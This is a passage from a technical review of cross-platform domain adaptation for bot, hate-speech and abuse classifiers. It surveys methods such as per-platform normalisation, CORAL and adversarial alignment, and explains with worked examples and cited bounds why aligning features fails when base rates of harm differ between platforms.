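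The worst error, 5.4 times the local one, came from a transfer between the Facebook network and the online community Advogato. Mežnar and colleagues think the transfer failed because the Facebook network is in one connected piece, while Advogato consists of 1,441 separate pieces. A rumour that starts in an isolated pair of accounts can reach only two people, and training data from a connected network contains no such cases.

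They used normalised features throughout, so their results show that such features can transfer but not that raw ones would have done worse. Their task is also easier than moderation in one respect, because the same simulated rules determine the outcome on every network, whereas people in similar positions on two platforms may behave differently.

### Bot detection in 2025 and 2026

*Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) notes that most research on social media bots uses Twitter (now X), so few studies test detectors across platforms. Even within Twitter, detectors trained on one collection of accounts often fail on another. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (2023) reports that, in classifiers using only simple counts such as followers and tweets, the features that best separated bots from people differed between collections. Rescaling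 cannot solve this problem. If follower count separates bots from people in one collection and tweet count does so in another, putting both features on a common scale does not change which one works in each collection.

Most recent bot detectors learn an alignment from the data instead of using a fixed formula. Shen, Dai and colleagues (2020) describe a common design in *Adversarial Deep Network Embedding for Cross-network Node Classification*. One part turns each account into a list of numbers, and another, the discriminator, predicts from those numbers which network the account came from. Training adjusts the numbers until the discriminator can no longer do this reliably, while keeping them useful for predicting the labels in the source network.

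*BotTrans* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several such methods on ten networks drawn from three collections of Twitter accounts. In the largest test, the researchers looked for bots in each network after training on the other nine. Two standard graph neural networks, which learn to combine an account's features with those of its neighbours, had average AUCs of 0.754 and 0.780 without alignment. The alignment method AdaGCN reached 0.825, and the researchers' own system, also called BotTrans, reached 0.852.

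Alignment did not always help. A method called GRADE scored 0.756, about the same as no alignment, and another called ACT scored 0.476, worse than chance. The choice of source networks also mattered. One of the unaligned models averaged an F1 of 0.71 when trained on the two most suitable networks and 0.59 on the two least suitable. Shi and colleagues found it hard to predict which sources would suit a target. They also assumed roughly equal numbers of bots and people, so their results do not cover cases where base rates differ.

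In *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning*, Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on 13 collections of accounts and tested them on two later ones, TwiBot-2020 and Fox-2023. Fox-2023 contains bots that use language models to write their posts. Performance was measured by macro F1, the average of the F1 for bots and the F1 for people, on a scale from 0 to 100. Four conventional classifiers that used profile data scored between 48 and 68 on TwiBot-2020, but between 23 and 36 on Fox-2023.

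Qiao and colleagues instead turned each profile into text, added a summary of the account's posts and trained a small language model on the result. They also added a discriminator and a step that draws bots from different collections closer together and does the same for people. The full system scored 77 on TwiBot-2020 and 94 on Fox-2023. Removing the discriminator lowered the score by about 1 point on TwiBot-2020 and 3 on Fox-2023.

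It is less clear how much the two alignment steps contribute together. Without either of them, the system scored 89 on Fox-2023 in one experiment. In another, a baseline described as the same model without those steps averaged 70, and its score varied widely between training runs. Alignment therefore accounts for between 5 and 24 points on that collection, depending on the comparison.

Neither of these studies compares raw features with the same features rescaled for each platform. The closest evidence from two platforms comes from accounts of Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran covert influence operations on both Twitter and Reddit. In *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) found that posting pace rescaled against each platform's ordinary users did no better than chance on Reddit (AUC 0.50), while unrescaled pace reached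 about 0.7. The two figures come from different selections of accounts and different models, so they do not prove that rescaling removed the signal, but they provide no evidence that it helped.

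## Does aligning text representations help hate-speech and abuse classifiers?

Aligning text representations has helped some classifiers of abusive text and harmed others. In a test of cyberbullying classifiers on three platforms, it recovered a little over a quarter of the performance lost when classifiers were moved from one platform to another. In experiments that allow a comparison, starting from a better language model has made more difference than alignment.

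All the alignment methods change the numbers that represent each post, such as word counts or embedding coordinates, so that the two platforms' posts look alike as groups. The simplest subtracts an average, and the most elaborate trains a second neural network.

### Subtracting each platform's average

Chen, Card and Jurafsky (2022), in *Modular Domain Adaptation*, proposed domain-specific normalisation, or DSNorm. A domain is any body of text with its own habits, such as a platform or a news topic. DSNorm starts from a list of ones and zeros that record which of 5,000 common words a text contains. It then subtracts each word's average within the domain:

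x′ = x − average of x over all texts in the domain

Suppose "idiot" appears in 10% of posts on the source platform and 2% on the target. A post that contains the word starts with a value of 1, and subtracting the platform's average gives 0.9 on the source and 0.98 on the target, where the word is rarer. The target's operator needs only unlabelled posts to compute the averages, and the developer never has to share the source data.

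A linear classifier multiplies each word's value by a weight and adds up the results, so when DSNorm subtracts the target's averages, every target score shifts by the same amount. This is equivalent to changing the threshold, so the order of the posts and the AUC stay the same. DSNorm can change the order only by changing the weights during training, which happens when a developer pools several source domains and subtracts a different average from each.

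Chen and colleagues tested DSNorm on news stories, research abstracts, product reviews and a mixed collection of opinions, but not on abuse. They held out one domain at a time and trained on the others. The labels meant the same thing in every domain, although some were more common in some domains than in others. DSNorm added 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points of accuracy to a linear classifier that already corrected for label frequencies. Replacing the uncorrected linear classifier with RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, added 4 to 14 points without any alignment.

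### Matching spreads and correlations

Many neural networks contain a step called batch normalisation, which turns each coordinate into a z-score and then applies a learned stretch γ and shift β:

h′ = γ × (h − mean) ÷ standard deviation + β

The adaptive version computes the mean and standard deviation from source posts during training and from target posts during use, but keeps γ and β the same. This is per-platform z-scoring inside a network. It again needs only unlabelled target posts. Unlike DSNorm, it can change how a linear classifier ranks the target's posts.

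Like any method that rescales features one at a time, z-scoring does not align combinations of them. Swearing and insults may usually occur together on the source, for example, but not on a gaming forum where members mostly swear at the game. CORAL, short for correlation alignment, removes such differences. Its objective is to minimise

‖C_S − C_T‖²

where C_S and C_T are the covariance matrices of the source and target embeddings, and the double bars with the square stand for the sum of squared differences between matching entries. A covariance matrix lists the variance of every coordinate and the covariance of every pair. In the simplest version of CORAL, the developer first centres the source embeddings on zero and then transforms them:

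x′ = C_T^(1/2) · C_S^(−1/2) · x

The developer trains the classifier on the transformed source embeddings, which have the same covariances as the target embeddings. The neural version instead adds the difference between the source and target covariance matrices to the training loss. Both versions need labelled source posts and unlabelled target posts. They need more target posts than z-scoring does, because an embedding with 768 coordinates has 295,296 distinct variances and covariances to estimate. CORAL also matches every correlation, including those unrelated to abuse.

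### Training an encoder to hide the platform

Domain-adversarial training goes beyond averages and correlations. It uses a discriminator like the one in the bot detectors, which predicts from a post's embedding which platform the post came from. The encoder, the network that produces the embeddings, and the abuse classifier together minimise

label loss − λ × platform loss

Label loss measures the classifier's errors on labelled source posts. Platform loss measures the discriminator's errors on posts from both platforms, which the discriminator is trained to minimise. The constant λ sets how much accuracy on source posts the encoder gives up to make the platforms harder to tell apart.

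Developers often implement this with gradient reversal. A gradient shows how to adjust each of a network's weights to reduce an error. The discriminator follows its gradient, but the encoder receives the same gradient with the sign flipped, so each training step makes the embeddings less informative about the platform. The developer needs unlabelled target posts during training and has to retrain for each new target. The method is risky if abuse is more common on one platform, because abusiveness then helps to identify the platform and training pushes the encoder to remove it from the embeddings.

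Chen and colleagues also tried gradient reversal, using only their source domains, and got inconsistent results with RoBERTa. Its accuracy at identifying how news stories framed an unfamiliar issue fell from 60% to 20%, below the 28% it would have scored by always choosing the most common of the 15 answers. On product reviews, its accuracy rose by half a percentage point.

### Cyberbullying on three platforms

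The most favourable cross-platform evidence comes from *Cyberbullying detection across social media platforms via platform-aware adversarial encoding* (Yi and Zubiaga, 2022). Its system, XP-CB, combines adversarial training with adaptive batch normalisation. It first trains an encoder and a classifier on labelled source posts, then copies the encoder for the target platform. Training adjusts the copy until a discriminator can no longer distinguish its embeddings of target posts from the original encoder's embeddings of source posts. A penalty discourages the copy from treating source posts differently than the original does. The source classifier can then be used on the target embeddings.

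Yi and Zubiaga used posts from Twitter, Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Formspring. The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for bullying and benign posts, with RoBERTa as the encoder.

| Source and target | Share of bullying, source and target | RoBERTa alone | XP-CB | RoBERTa trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formspring to Twitter | 8%, 32% | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
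| Wikipedia to Twitter | 11%, 32% | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Twitter to Wikipedia | 32%, 11% | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Twitter to Formspring | 32%, 8% | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Formspring to Wikipedia | 8%, 11% | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Wikipedia to Formspring | 11%, 8% | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

XP-CB improved all six transfers, by an average of 7 points with RoBERTa and 9 with the older model BERT. Both gains closed just under 30% of the gap between transfer and local training. Some of the scores before XP-CB were very low. Labelling every tweet benign would give a macro F1 of about 0.40, so RoBERTa trained on Formspring had learned little of use on Twitter.

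Transfers between Formspring and Wikipedia worked best. Yi and Zubiaga suggest this is because both have longer posts than Twitter. But the two datasets also have similar base rates, and either similarity could explain the result. The definitions also differed. The Twitter annotators had marked racism and sexism, which Yi and Zubiaga relabelled as cyberbullying to match the other datasets. They report results only for the complete XP-CB system, so we can't tell how much adaptive batch normalisation contributed.

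### Three collections of tweets

Bose, Illina and Fohr (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Cross-corpora Abusive Language Detection*, found that standard alignment methods did worse than no alignment. Their three datasets all came from Twitter but differed in how much abuse they contained and what kind. Abuse made up 27% of the Waseem dataset, and most of it was subtle sexism. Abuse made up 42% of HatEval, which covers abuse of women and immigrants, and 83% of the Davidson dataset, whose compilers had searched for words from a hate-speech lexicon.

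Bose and colleagues started with HateBERT, a version of BERT trained further on more than a million Reddit messages from banned communities. They trained it to recognise abuse in one collection and tested it on another, for all six pairs of collections.

| Method | How it adapts to the target | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | No adaptation | 61.2 |
| HateBERT with target text | Learns to fill in hidden words in target tweets | 62.9 |
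| PERL | Uses words that both collections share | 56.8 |
| PBLM | Uses words that both collections share | 54.0 |
| HATN | Adversarial training, and shared words | 51.4 |
| AAD | Adversarial training | 49.8 |

Filling in hidden words only teaches the model how people write in the target collection. It needs no labels and does not force the two collections to look alike. Nearly all the benefit came when Davidson was the target, with gains of 7 and 4 points. In the other four cases, the change was between −1.3 and 1.6 points.

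The adversarial methods failed worst between Waseem and Davidson, the pair whose base rates differ most. HATN scored 28.0 and AAD 35.6, compared with 60.1 for unadapted HateBERT. Bose and colleagues point out that these methods match the collections without regard to class, so abusive tweets from the target can end up among benign tweets from the source.

PERL and PBLM rely on words that are frequent in both collections and closely associated with the source label. To see whether such words kept their associations, Bose and colleagues counted how many abusive and benign tweets contained each one. Only 19% of the words leaned clearly towards the same class in Waseem and Davidson, compared with 51% in HatEval and Davidson. But these counts also depend on the proportion of abusive tweets in each collection. A neutral word, equally likely to appear in an abusive or a benign tweet, would appear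 in about 0.4 abusive tweets for each benign one in Waseem and about 5 in Davidson, so it would be counted as having switched classes.

The comparison also puts the alignment methods at a disadvantage, because none of the four started from HateBERT. PERL and AAD used ordinary BERT, and the other two used older word vectors. When Bose and colleagues used HateBERT as PERL's encoder and trained all the layers, PERL's average rose from 56.8 to 60.8, almost the same as unadapted HateBERT. Alignment with PERL therefore did little harm on average but brought no benefit.

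### OpenAI's early moderation system

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI used adversarial training in its moderation system. The source was public text and the target was traffic to OpenAI's own models, where the texts were much longer.

An ordinary discriminator can become so accurate that its gradient almost vanishes, leaving the encoder with nothing to learn from. Markov and colleagues therefore used a critic, which gives each text a number instead of guessing where it came from. The platform term became

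|average critic score on source − average critic score on target|

Training adjusts the critic to maximise this difference and the encoder to reduce it. Limits on the critic's weights stop it from enlarging the difference simply by scaling up all its scores. With suitable limits, the largest difference a critic can achieve is the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart the two distributions are.

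The researchers trained classifiers on about 90,000 labelled public texts, with and without aligning the text representations to those of 100,000 unlabelled texts from OpenAI's traffic. They later added 69,000 synthetic examples and 60,000 labelled texts from that traffic. The table gives average precision on held-out traffic.

| Category | Public labels | Public labels, aligned | All labels | All labels, aligned |
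|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 0.417 | 0.491 | 0.843 | 0.818 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.281 | 0.621 | 0.632 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.453 | 0.443 | 0.533 |
| Average of all eight categories | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Alignment helped most when OpenAI had no labels from its own traffic. The average gain fell from 15 points to 8 with the synthetic examples and to less than 2 with the full set of labels. Alignment also became less reliable, and with public and synthetic data it lowered average precision for hateful content from 0.551 to 0.476.

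Markov and colleagues did not control for base rates or definitions. In a random sample of the traffic, 0.17% was hateful, but they do not give the corresponding share for the public training data. OpenAI's annotators labelled some of the public texts, while others came from academic datasets with their own categories. In September 2024 OpenAI released a successor built on its general-purpose model GPT-4o.

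### Features meant to keep their meaning

Some researchers have tried to find features of hate speech that mean the same thing on every platform, instead of aligning the platforms' text representations as a whole. This method needs no posts from the target platform during training, but it works only if the chosen features are stable across platforms.

*PEACE* (Sheth, Kumarage and colleagues, 2023) relies on two cues, negative sentiment and aggression. It uses a ready-made model for each cue to find the words that model attends to most, and its hate-speech classifier gives those words more weight. Across 20 transfers between five datasets, PEACE had an average macro F1 of 0.70, compared with 0.64 for HateBERT. Within a single dataset the two were about equal, at 0.87 and 0.88. The cues are less useful for veiled hatred. On Facebook comments, PEACE made more errors on offensive remarks than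 on calls for violence, where aggression is easy to detect.

A year later, *Causality Guided Disentanglement for Cross-Platform Hate Speech Detection* (Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024) introduced CATCH. Because platforms differ in which groups people attack, CATCH splits each embedding into a part that predicts the targeted group and a part that predicts whether the post is hateful. A decoder reconstructs the post from both parts, which helps the parts retain information. The final classifier uses only the part about hatefulness. Training requires source posts labelled with the targeted group, and many datasets lack these labels.

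CATCH averaged 0.66 across 12 transfers between Gab, Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, compared with 0.62 for PEACE and 0.61 for HateBERT. On the platform they were trained on, CATCH averaged 0.81 and HateBERT 0.89. This is a reasonable trade if the classifier will only run on other platforms, but a poor one if the operator also wants to use it on the original platform.

Contrastive learning makes a weaker assumption about what is stable. Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2022), in *Cross-Platform and Cross-Domain Abusive Language Detection with Supervised Contrastive Learning*, train the encoder to give abusive posts similar embeddings whatever their platform, and to do the same for benign posts. For two posts i and j with the same label, the loss is

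−log [exp(s_ij ÷ τ) ÷ sum of exp(s_ik ÷ τ) over all other posts k]

Here s_ij is the similarity of the two embeddings, and τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar posts. The loss is small when i is closer to j than to other posts. The system, SCL-Fish, also favours training steps that reduce errors on all the source platforms at once. It needs labelled posts from several platforms, but none from the target.

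Khondaker and colleagues trained classifiers on Wikipedia, Twitter and a mixture of Facebook and YouTube comments, then tested them on eight other datasets. SCL-Fish had an average macro F1 of 65.4, only 0.7 points higher than the 64.7 of a model with ordinary training on the same pooled data.

The share of hateful or abusive posts varied between datasets in the tests of all three systems, from 20% to 57% for PEACE, 27% to 76% for CATCH and 13% to 96% for SCL-Fish. Much of this variation comes from how researchers collected the posts. All three used data from Gab, but hateful or abusive posts made up 24% of one Gab dataset, 76% of another and 96% of the third, so a transfer "to Gab" can mean three quite different tests. The definitions also varied. Khondaker and colleagues counted all offensive language as abuse, while the other two systems aimed to detect hate speech.

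The research group behind PEACE and CATCH has since studied changes in style. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* describes CADET, which divides a post's embedding into the writer's motivation, the targeted group, the style and the wider context. Training switches the style part of the embedding between explicit and implicit and penalises any change in the prediction. CADET reached an average macro F1 of 0.81 when transferred between explicit and implicit hate speech, 13% higher than the best earlier method. This test varied the style rather than the platform, although platforms do differ in how openly people express hatred.

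### How much have larger language models helped?

Older comparisons can exaggerate the effect of a better encoder. Yi and Zubiaga list an average cross-platform macro F1 of 0.24 for a neural network from 2018 and 0.60 for plain BERT. But the older network scores only 0.03 when trained on Formspring and tested on Twitter, where labelling every tweet benign would score 0.40. Unless nearly all its predictions were wrong, the 0.03 is probably the F1 for bullying posts alone, which would make the two averages not comparable.

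Large language models can classify posts without any source data, which complicates the comparison. The CATCH researchers gave GPT-4 a few labelled examples from each platform and asked whether other posts were hateful. Its average macro F1 was 0.65, close to the 0.66 that CATCH averaged across its 12 transfers. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is far behind current models.

In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, on 36 English datasets about hate speech and abuse. To test transfer, they repeated the training without the dataset they planned to test on. The table shows macro F1 for the five tasks of deciding whether a post is abusive in some way. It also includes GPT-5 mini, which had no special training for any of these tasks.

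| Dataset and question | Qwen3-4B, no special training | Trained on other datasets | Trained on all datasets | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI18: misogynistic? | 59.8 | 78.4 | 81.0 | 70.9 |
| EDOS: sexist? | 66.7 | 76.0 | 83.7 | 73.0 |
| HASOC19: hateful or offensive? | 71.5 | 70.3 | 76.7 | 72.7 |
| HatEval: hateful? | 58.1 | 52.5 | 56.8 | 66.8 |
| OffensEval20: offensive? | 80.8 | 88.8 | 92.8 | 89.7 |
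| Average | 67.4 | 73.2 | 78.2 | 74.6 |

The model scored an average of 5 points lower without the test dataset's own training examples, while BERT and RoBERTa lost between 25 and 30 points when they moved between Yi and Zubiaga's platforms. The smaller drop doesn't show that newer models have closed most of the gap, because Edman and colleagues held out datasets rather than platforms, and most of the test datasets contain tweets, as do many of the datasets that remained in training. GPT-5 mini's results are better evidence that they have. It received none of this training but did slightly better on average than the model trained on other datasets, though it may have seen some of these public datasets before.

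Training on labels from other datasets could still make a classifier worse. Three of the datasets also have labels for whether an abusive post has a specific target. On all three, Qwen3-4B did worse at this task after training on the other datasets than with no special training, and on HASOC19 its score fell from 63.4 to 44.0. Edman and colleagues suspect the cause was differences in annotation rules or in how researchers collected the posts. About half of the relevant HatEval posts had a specific target, compared with 85% or more in the other two datasets.

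Small encoders remain cheaper to run on every post, but they can fail badly on a new dataset. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, trained a multilingual version of BERT on one English dataset and tested it on another. Macro F1 fell from 0.795 to 0.431, below the 0.47 they would have got by flagging every post. Even after they added about 2,800 labelled English posts from the second dataset to the training data, along with posts in French and Arabic, the score was at most 0.54.

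Ren and colleagues mainly blame the annotation standards. The first dataset emphasises profanity and direct insults, while the second counts many indirect expressions of prejudice as offensive. But the share of offensive posts also rose from about a third to 88%, so their experiment cannot separate the effects of the new definition and the higher base rate.

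## Why does normalisation fail when harm is more common on one platform?

Per-platform normalisation computes its constants from all of a platform's posts, including the harmful ones. If harm is more common on the source than on the target, the platforms' averages will differ for that reason alone. Normalising removes this difference along with any difference in posting habits. A classifier that correctly flags half of the source's posts will then flag about half of the target's, even if almost all of the target's posts are benign.

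### Two platforms that differ only in base rate

Suppose one feature, such as a toxicity score, separates harmful posts from benign ones equally well on both platforms. On each platform, scores for benign posts follow N(0,1), a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and scores for harmful posts follow N(4,1), the same curve centred on 4. Only the proportion of harmful posts differs, at 50% of the source data and 2% of the target's posts, which makes this pure label shift.

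With a base rate of b, the feature's overall mean and variance are

mean = 4b

variance = 1 + 16 × b × (1 − b)

The variance within each class is 1, and the squared distance between the two class means is 16. The feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2.24 on the source platform, and a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 1.15 on the target platform.

The best threshold on the source is 2, halfway between the two classes. The table shows how the classifier performs on 10,000 posts from the target, 200 of them harmful.

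| Feature | Threshold in the target's raw units | Harmful posts caught | Benign posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 2 | 195 (97.7%) | 223 (2.3%) | 47% |
| Z-scored | 0.08 | 200 (nearly 100%) | 4,588 (47%) | 4% |

The raw threshold catches the same share of harmful posts on the target as on the source, and wrongly flags the same share of benign ones. Z-scoring moves the threshold on the target. A raw value of 2 is the source mean, so its z-score is 0, but a z-score of 0 on the target corresponds to a raw value of 0.08, which is in the middle of the benign posts.

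The target's mean is lower here only because fewer of its posts are harmful. Subtracting each platform's mean would be correct if every post on the target scored about 2 points lower, perhaps because its members use milder language. We can't tell these two situations apart from the mean and standard deviation alone, so z-scoring makes the same adjustment in both.

*Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (Burns and Steinhardt, 2021) gives a similar example. The two classes are centred on −2 and 2 and are equally common in the source, but seven eighths of the target belongs to the lower class. Matching the means moves the centre of that class from −2 to −0.5, which raises the share of it on the wrong side of the threshold at 0 from 2% to 31%.

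Other scaling formulas have the same problem. The source's median is also 2, and the target's is 0.03, so replacing the mean with the median changes almost nothing. With quantile normalisation, the classifier flags the top half of the posts on any platform, including 49% of the benign posts on the target.

If the source and target platforms are swapped, the classifier misses harmful posts instead. When 2% of the source's posts and 50% of the target's are harmful, z-scoring moves the threshold from 2 to 5.7, and the classifier catches only 4% of the target's harmful posts.

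Smaller differences in base rate also matter. If 10% of posts on the source platform and 2% on the target are harmful, and the developer chooses the threshold that minimises errors on the source, precision on the target is 78% with the raw feature and 29% with z-scores. Z-scores raise recall from 93% to 99%, but the classifier flags nine times as many benign posts.

### What happens to the ranking

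With a single feature, z-scoring does not change the order of the target platform's posts, so AUC in the worked example is 0.998 both before and after. An operator who looked only at AUC would miss the problem. An operator who could choose a new threshold on the target could avoid it, since a threshold of 2 in raw units corresponds to a z-score of 1.68.

With several features, z-scoring can also change how posts are ranked, because harm increases the spread of some features more than others. Suppose a second feature is only weakly related to harm, with benign posts following N(0,1) and harmful posts N(1,1), independently of the first feature within each class. In the best linear rule on the source, the first feature has four times the weight of the second. The first feature's standard deviation falls from 2.24 on the source to 1.15 on the target, while the second's falls only from 1.12 to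 1.01. Z-scoring divides each feature by its standard deviation, so on the target the first feature has about seven times the weight of the second.

This changes the ranking of some posts, but in this case it hurts performance only slightly, and far less than the misplaced threshold does. AUC still rounds to 0.998 because the extra weight goes to the better feature.

### A lower limit on the errors

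The failure does not depend on bell curves. Consider any classifier that flags the same share of posts, a, on both platforms. On each platform, the share flagged minus the share harmful equals the false positives minus the false negatives, both counted as shares of all posts. The error rate is the sum of those two quantities, so it must be at least |a − b|. Adding the two platforms together gives

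source error + target error ≥ |a − b_source| + |a − b_target| ≥ |b_source − b_target|

In the example, the classifier's error rates on the two platforms must sum to at least 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.48. If the classifier is perfect on the source, it flags half the posts there and must misclassify at least 48% of posts on the target. The inequality would also hold if the errors fell on the source, but they usually fall on the target because developers train on source labels.

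Z-scoring matches only the mean and the spread, so the share of content flagged can differ slightly between the platforms. If it does, the limit falls by at most that difference. The z-scored classifier flags 50% of the source and 48% of the target, which lowers the limit to 0.46. Its actual error rates are 0.02 and 0.46, for a total of 0.48.

This limit applies only when both platforms share one decision threshold. It does not constrain AUC, and an operator can avoid it by setting a separate threshold for the target platform.

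Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a related limit that depends on how closely the features match. They measure the difference between two distributions by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, D_JS, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. To compute it, one averages the two distributions and then measures how much each differs from that average. If Y stands for the labels and Z for the aligned features, then

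source error + target error ≥ ½ × [√D_JS(Y_source, Y_target) − √D_JS(Z_source, Z_target)]²

as long as the first square root is at least as large as the second.

The proof uses the square root of D_JS as a distance. The distance between the two platforms' true labels is at most the sum of three distances: from true labels to predictions on the first platform, from those predictions to the predictions on the second platform, and from predictions to true labels on the second platform. Turning features into predictions cannot increase the distance between platforms, so the second of these is at most the distance between the features. Each of the other two is at most the square root of the error rate on that platform. If the features match and the labels do not, the square roots of the two error rates must add up to at least the distance between the labels.

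For base rates of 50% and 2%, D_JS is 0.256, so with perfect alignment the total error is at least 0.128. This is much weaker than the elementary limit of 0.48. With perfect alignment, the elementary limit is always at least twice the Jensen-Shannon limit, because D_JS between two sets of harmful-or-benign labels never exceeds the difference in base rates. The Jensen-Shannon limit can be more useful when alignment is partial, since it sometimes stays above zero after the elementary limit has fallen to zero. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their limit is not the tightest possible.

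They also extend the limit to methods that transform the source and the target differently, so using separate transformations does not avoid it. These methods include per-platform normalisation, which uses separate constants for each platform, and systems such as XP-CB, which trains a second encoder for the target.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues generalise the bound to any number of classes. They also show that it holds for conditional adversarial training, in which the discriminator sees the classifier's predictions alongside the features, even though the predictions might be expected to help match harmful posts with harmful posts. They conclude that methods which match features and minimise source error are "fundamentally flawed" when base rates differ. This is somewhat too strong for small differences. If the base rates are 3% and 2%, the elementary limit is only 0.01, and alignment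 could easily remove more errors than that.

The same researchers prove that when the class-conditional distributions of the features match between platforms, the two error rates sum to at most twice the highest error rate for any class on the source platform. The raw features in the worked example meet this condition. Each class there has an error rate of 2.3%, so the total for the raw feature is at most 4.6%, whereas perfect alignment would force it to at least 48%.

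An operator might hope to align the platforms as a whole and also keep harmful posts matched with harmful posts. Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, prove that this is generally impossible under label shift. For two classes the argument is short. Let H be the distribution of features among harmful posts and B the distribution among benign ones, and suppose both are the same on the two platforms. Each platform's overall distribution is b × H + (1 − b) × B, so the difference between the platforms is

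(b_source − b_target) × (H − B)

This is zero only if the base rates are equal or H and B are identical. If the base rates differ, perfect alignment must therefore either match some harmful posts with benign ones or make the two kinds of post indistinguishable.

### Experiments with missing digits

The experiments that vary base rates most carefully use images, because researchers can add or remove whole classes without changing the rest of the data. In *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, as both source and target, and removed one digit class after another from the target only. Nothing else changed, so a classifier trained on the source needed no adaptation.

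They nevertheless trained DANN, the standard adversarial method with gradient reversal, to make the two sets of images indistinguishable. Its errors on the target increased steadily as they removed more digits. They repeated the test with a target that did need adaptation, in which the digits were superimposed on random photographs. DANN helped when few digits were missing, but as more were removed, it eventually did no better than a classifier trained only on the source.

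Johansson and colleagues also kept DANN's features fixed and retrained only the final classifier, using target labels. This restored nearly all the accuracy of a model trained entirely on the target. As in the worked example, the features still contained enough information to separate the classes, but the classifier trained on the source had put the boundary in the wrong place. DANN's features did separate the classes less clearly when digits were missing, so part of the damage was in the features themselves.

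Zhao and colleagues trained DANN to transfer between three collections of digits whose class proportions differ naturally. Accuracy on the target rose quickly in the first ten or so training steps, then slowly declined while accuracy on the source kept improving. We would expect this pattern if closer alignment eventually lowers target accuracy. But the three collections also differ in appearance, so the decline could have other causes.

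### RLSbench and a test on toxic comments

Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger comparison in *RLSbench*. They used 14 datasets of images, text and tabular records, and randomly changed the class proportions in the target by varying amounts. This produced 560 pairs of source and target. They trained more than 30,000 models on these pairs, using 13 adaptation methods.

Most of the methods beat an unadapted classifier when class proportions stayed the same or changed slightly. Under the most severe changes, nearly all of them, including those that only recompute means and standard deviations, often did worse than the unadapted classifier. The one exception on the image datasets was Noisy Student, which trains on its own guesses about the target's labels and does not try to match the two distributions.

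The text dataset CivilComments contains toxic and non-toxic comments on online articles. Across all the changes in class proportions, the unadapted classifier averaged 86.8% accuracy and DANN 86.6%, so alignment made almost no difference. The source and target comments came from different articles in the same collection, which left little for alignment to correct. Adjusting each classifier's output for an estimate of the target's base rate, which requires no target labels, raised average accuracy to 89.1% for the unadapted classifier and 88.8% for DANN. These averages don't show how DANN did under the most severe changes.

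In *CASUAL*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2023) changed class proportions in the same way and reported separate results for each level of severity. The table shows the average accuracy per class on three image tasks.

| Source and target | Method | Class proportions unchanged | Most severe change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two collections of digits | No adaptation | 73.9 | 73.8 |
| Two collections of digits | DANN | 96.2 | 72.3 |
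| Two collections of photographs | No adaptation | 69.9 | 67.9 |
| Two collections of photographs | DANN | 75.9 | 69.5 |
| Computer-generated and real images | No adaptation | 55.6 | 55.1 |
| Computer-generated and real images | DANN | 75.5 | 56.4 |

When proportions were unchanged, DANN's advantage was 20 points or more on two of the tasks and 6 points on the photographs. Under the most severe change, it disappeared on the digits and shrank to about 1 point on the computer-generated and real images and to less than 2 on the photographs. The unadapted classifier's score barely changed, as theory predicts for a measure that weights every class equally. These results make DANN look better in one respect, because Nguyen and colleagues had already added Garg and colleagues' corrections for unequal class proportions. But those corrections also favour common classes over rare ones, which can lower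 an average that counts every class equally, so they may account for part of DANN's decline.

### Batch normalisation with one class missing

Adaptive batch normalisation is the closest of these methods to per-platform z-scoring, because it recomputes a mean and standard deviation for each coordinate inside a trained network. It can work well when class proportions stay the same. Burns and Steinhardt found that it raised accuracy from 72% to 84% on CIFAR-10-C, a set of photographs in ten classes with added noise, blur and other distortions.

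As the target contained fewer classes, the benefit of adapting the normalisation layers shrank and then reversed. With only one class left, accuracy fell below 50%. Adapting the layers closest to the output caused most of the loss. Early layers respond to edges and colours, which are much the same in every class, while later layers respond to the classes themselves. Leaving the last 16 of the network's 37 normalisation layers unadapted kept accuracy high even with a single class.

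Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, isolated the effect of class proportions by using undistorted photographs from the same distribution before and after adaptation. Their network's accuracy fell from 95% to about 20% when they recomputed its normalisation statistics from batches that each contained a single class.

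Accuracy falls most for the most common class. Vianna and colleagues explain that the later layers of a well-trained network place each class in its own tight cluster, with the clusters in roughly perpendicular directions. If one class dominates the target data, the overall mean is close to the centre of that class. Subtracting this mean moves the dominant class towards the decision boundary, while the other clusters hardly move relative to their own boundaries. On most social platforms the dominant class is benign posts, so these errors would be benign posts wrongly flagged as harmful.

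Single-class batches are an extreme test, and a moderate change in base rate can be harmless. Vianna and colleagues also trained a network to recognise fatty liver disease in ultrasound images from one hospital, 84% of which showed the disease. They tested it on images from another institution, 69% of which did. Most adaptation methods, including recomputing batch statistics, did at least as well as the unadapted network. Normalisation could correct for differences in equipment and patients, and the change in base rate was too small to cancel that benefit.

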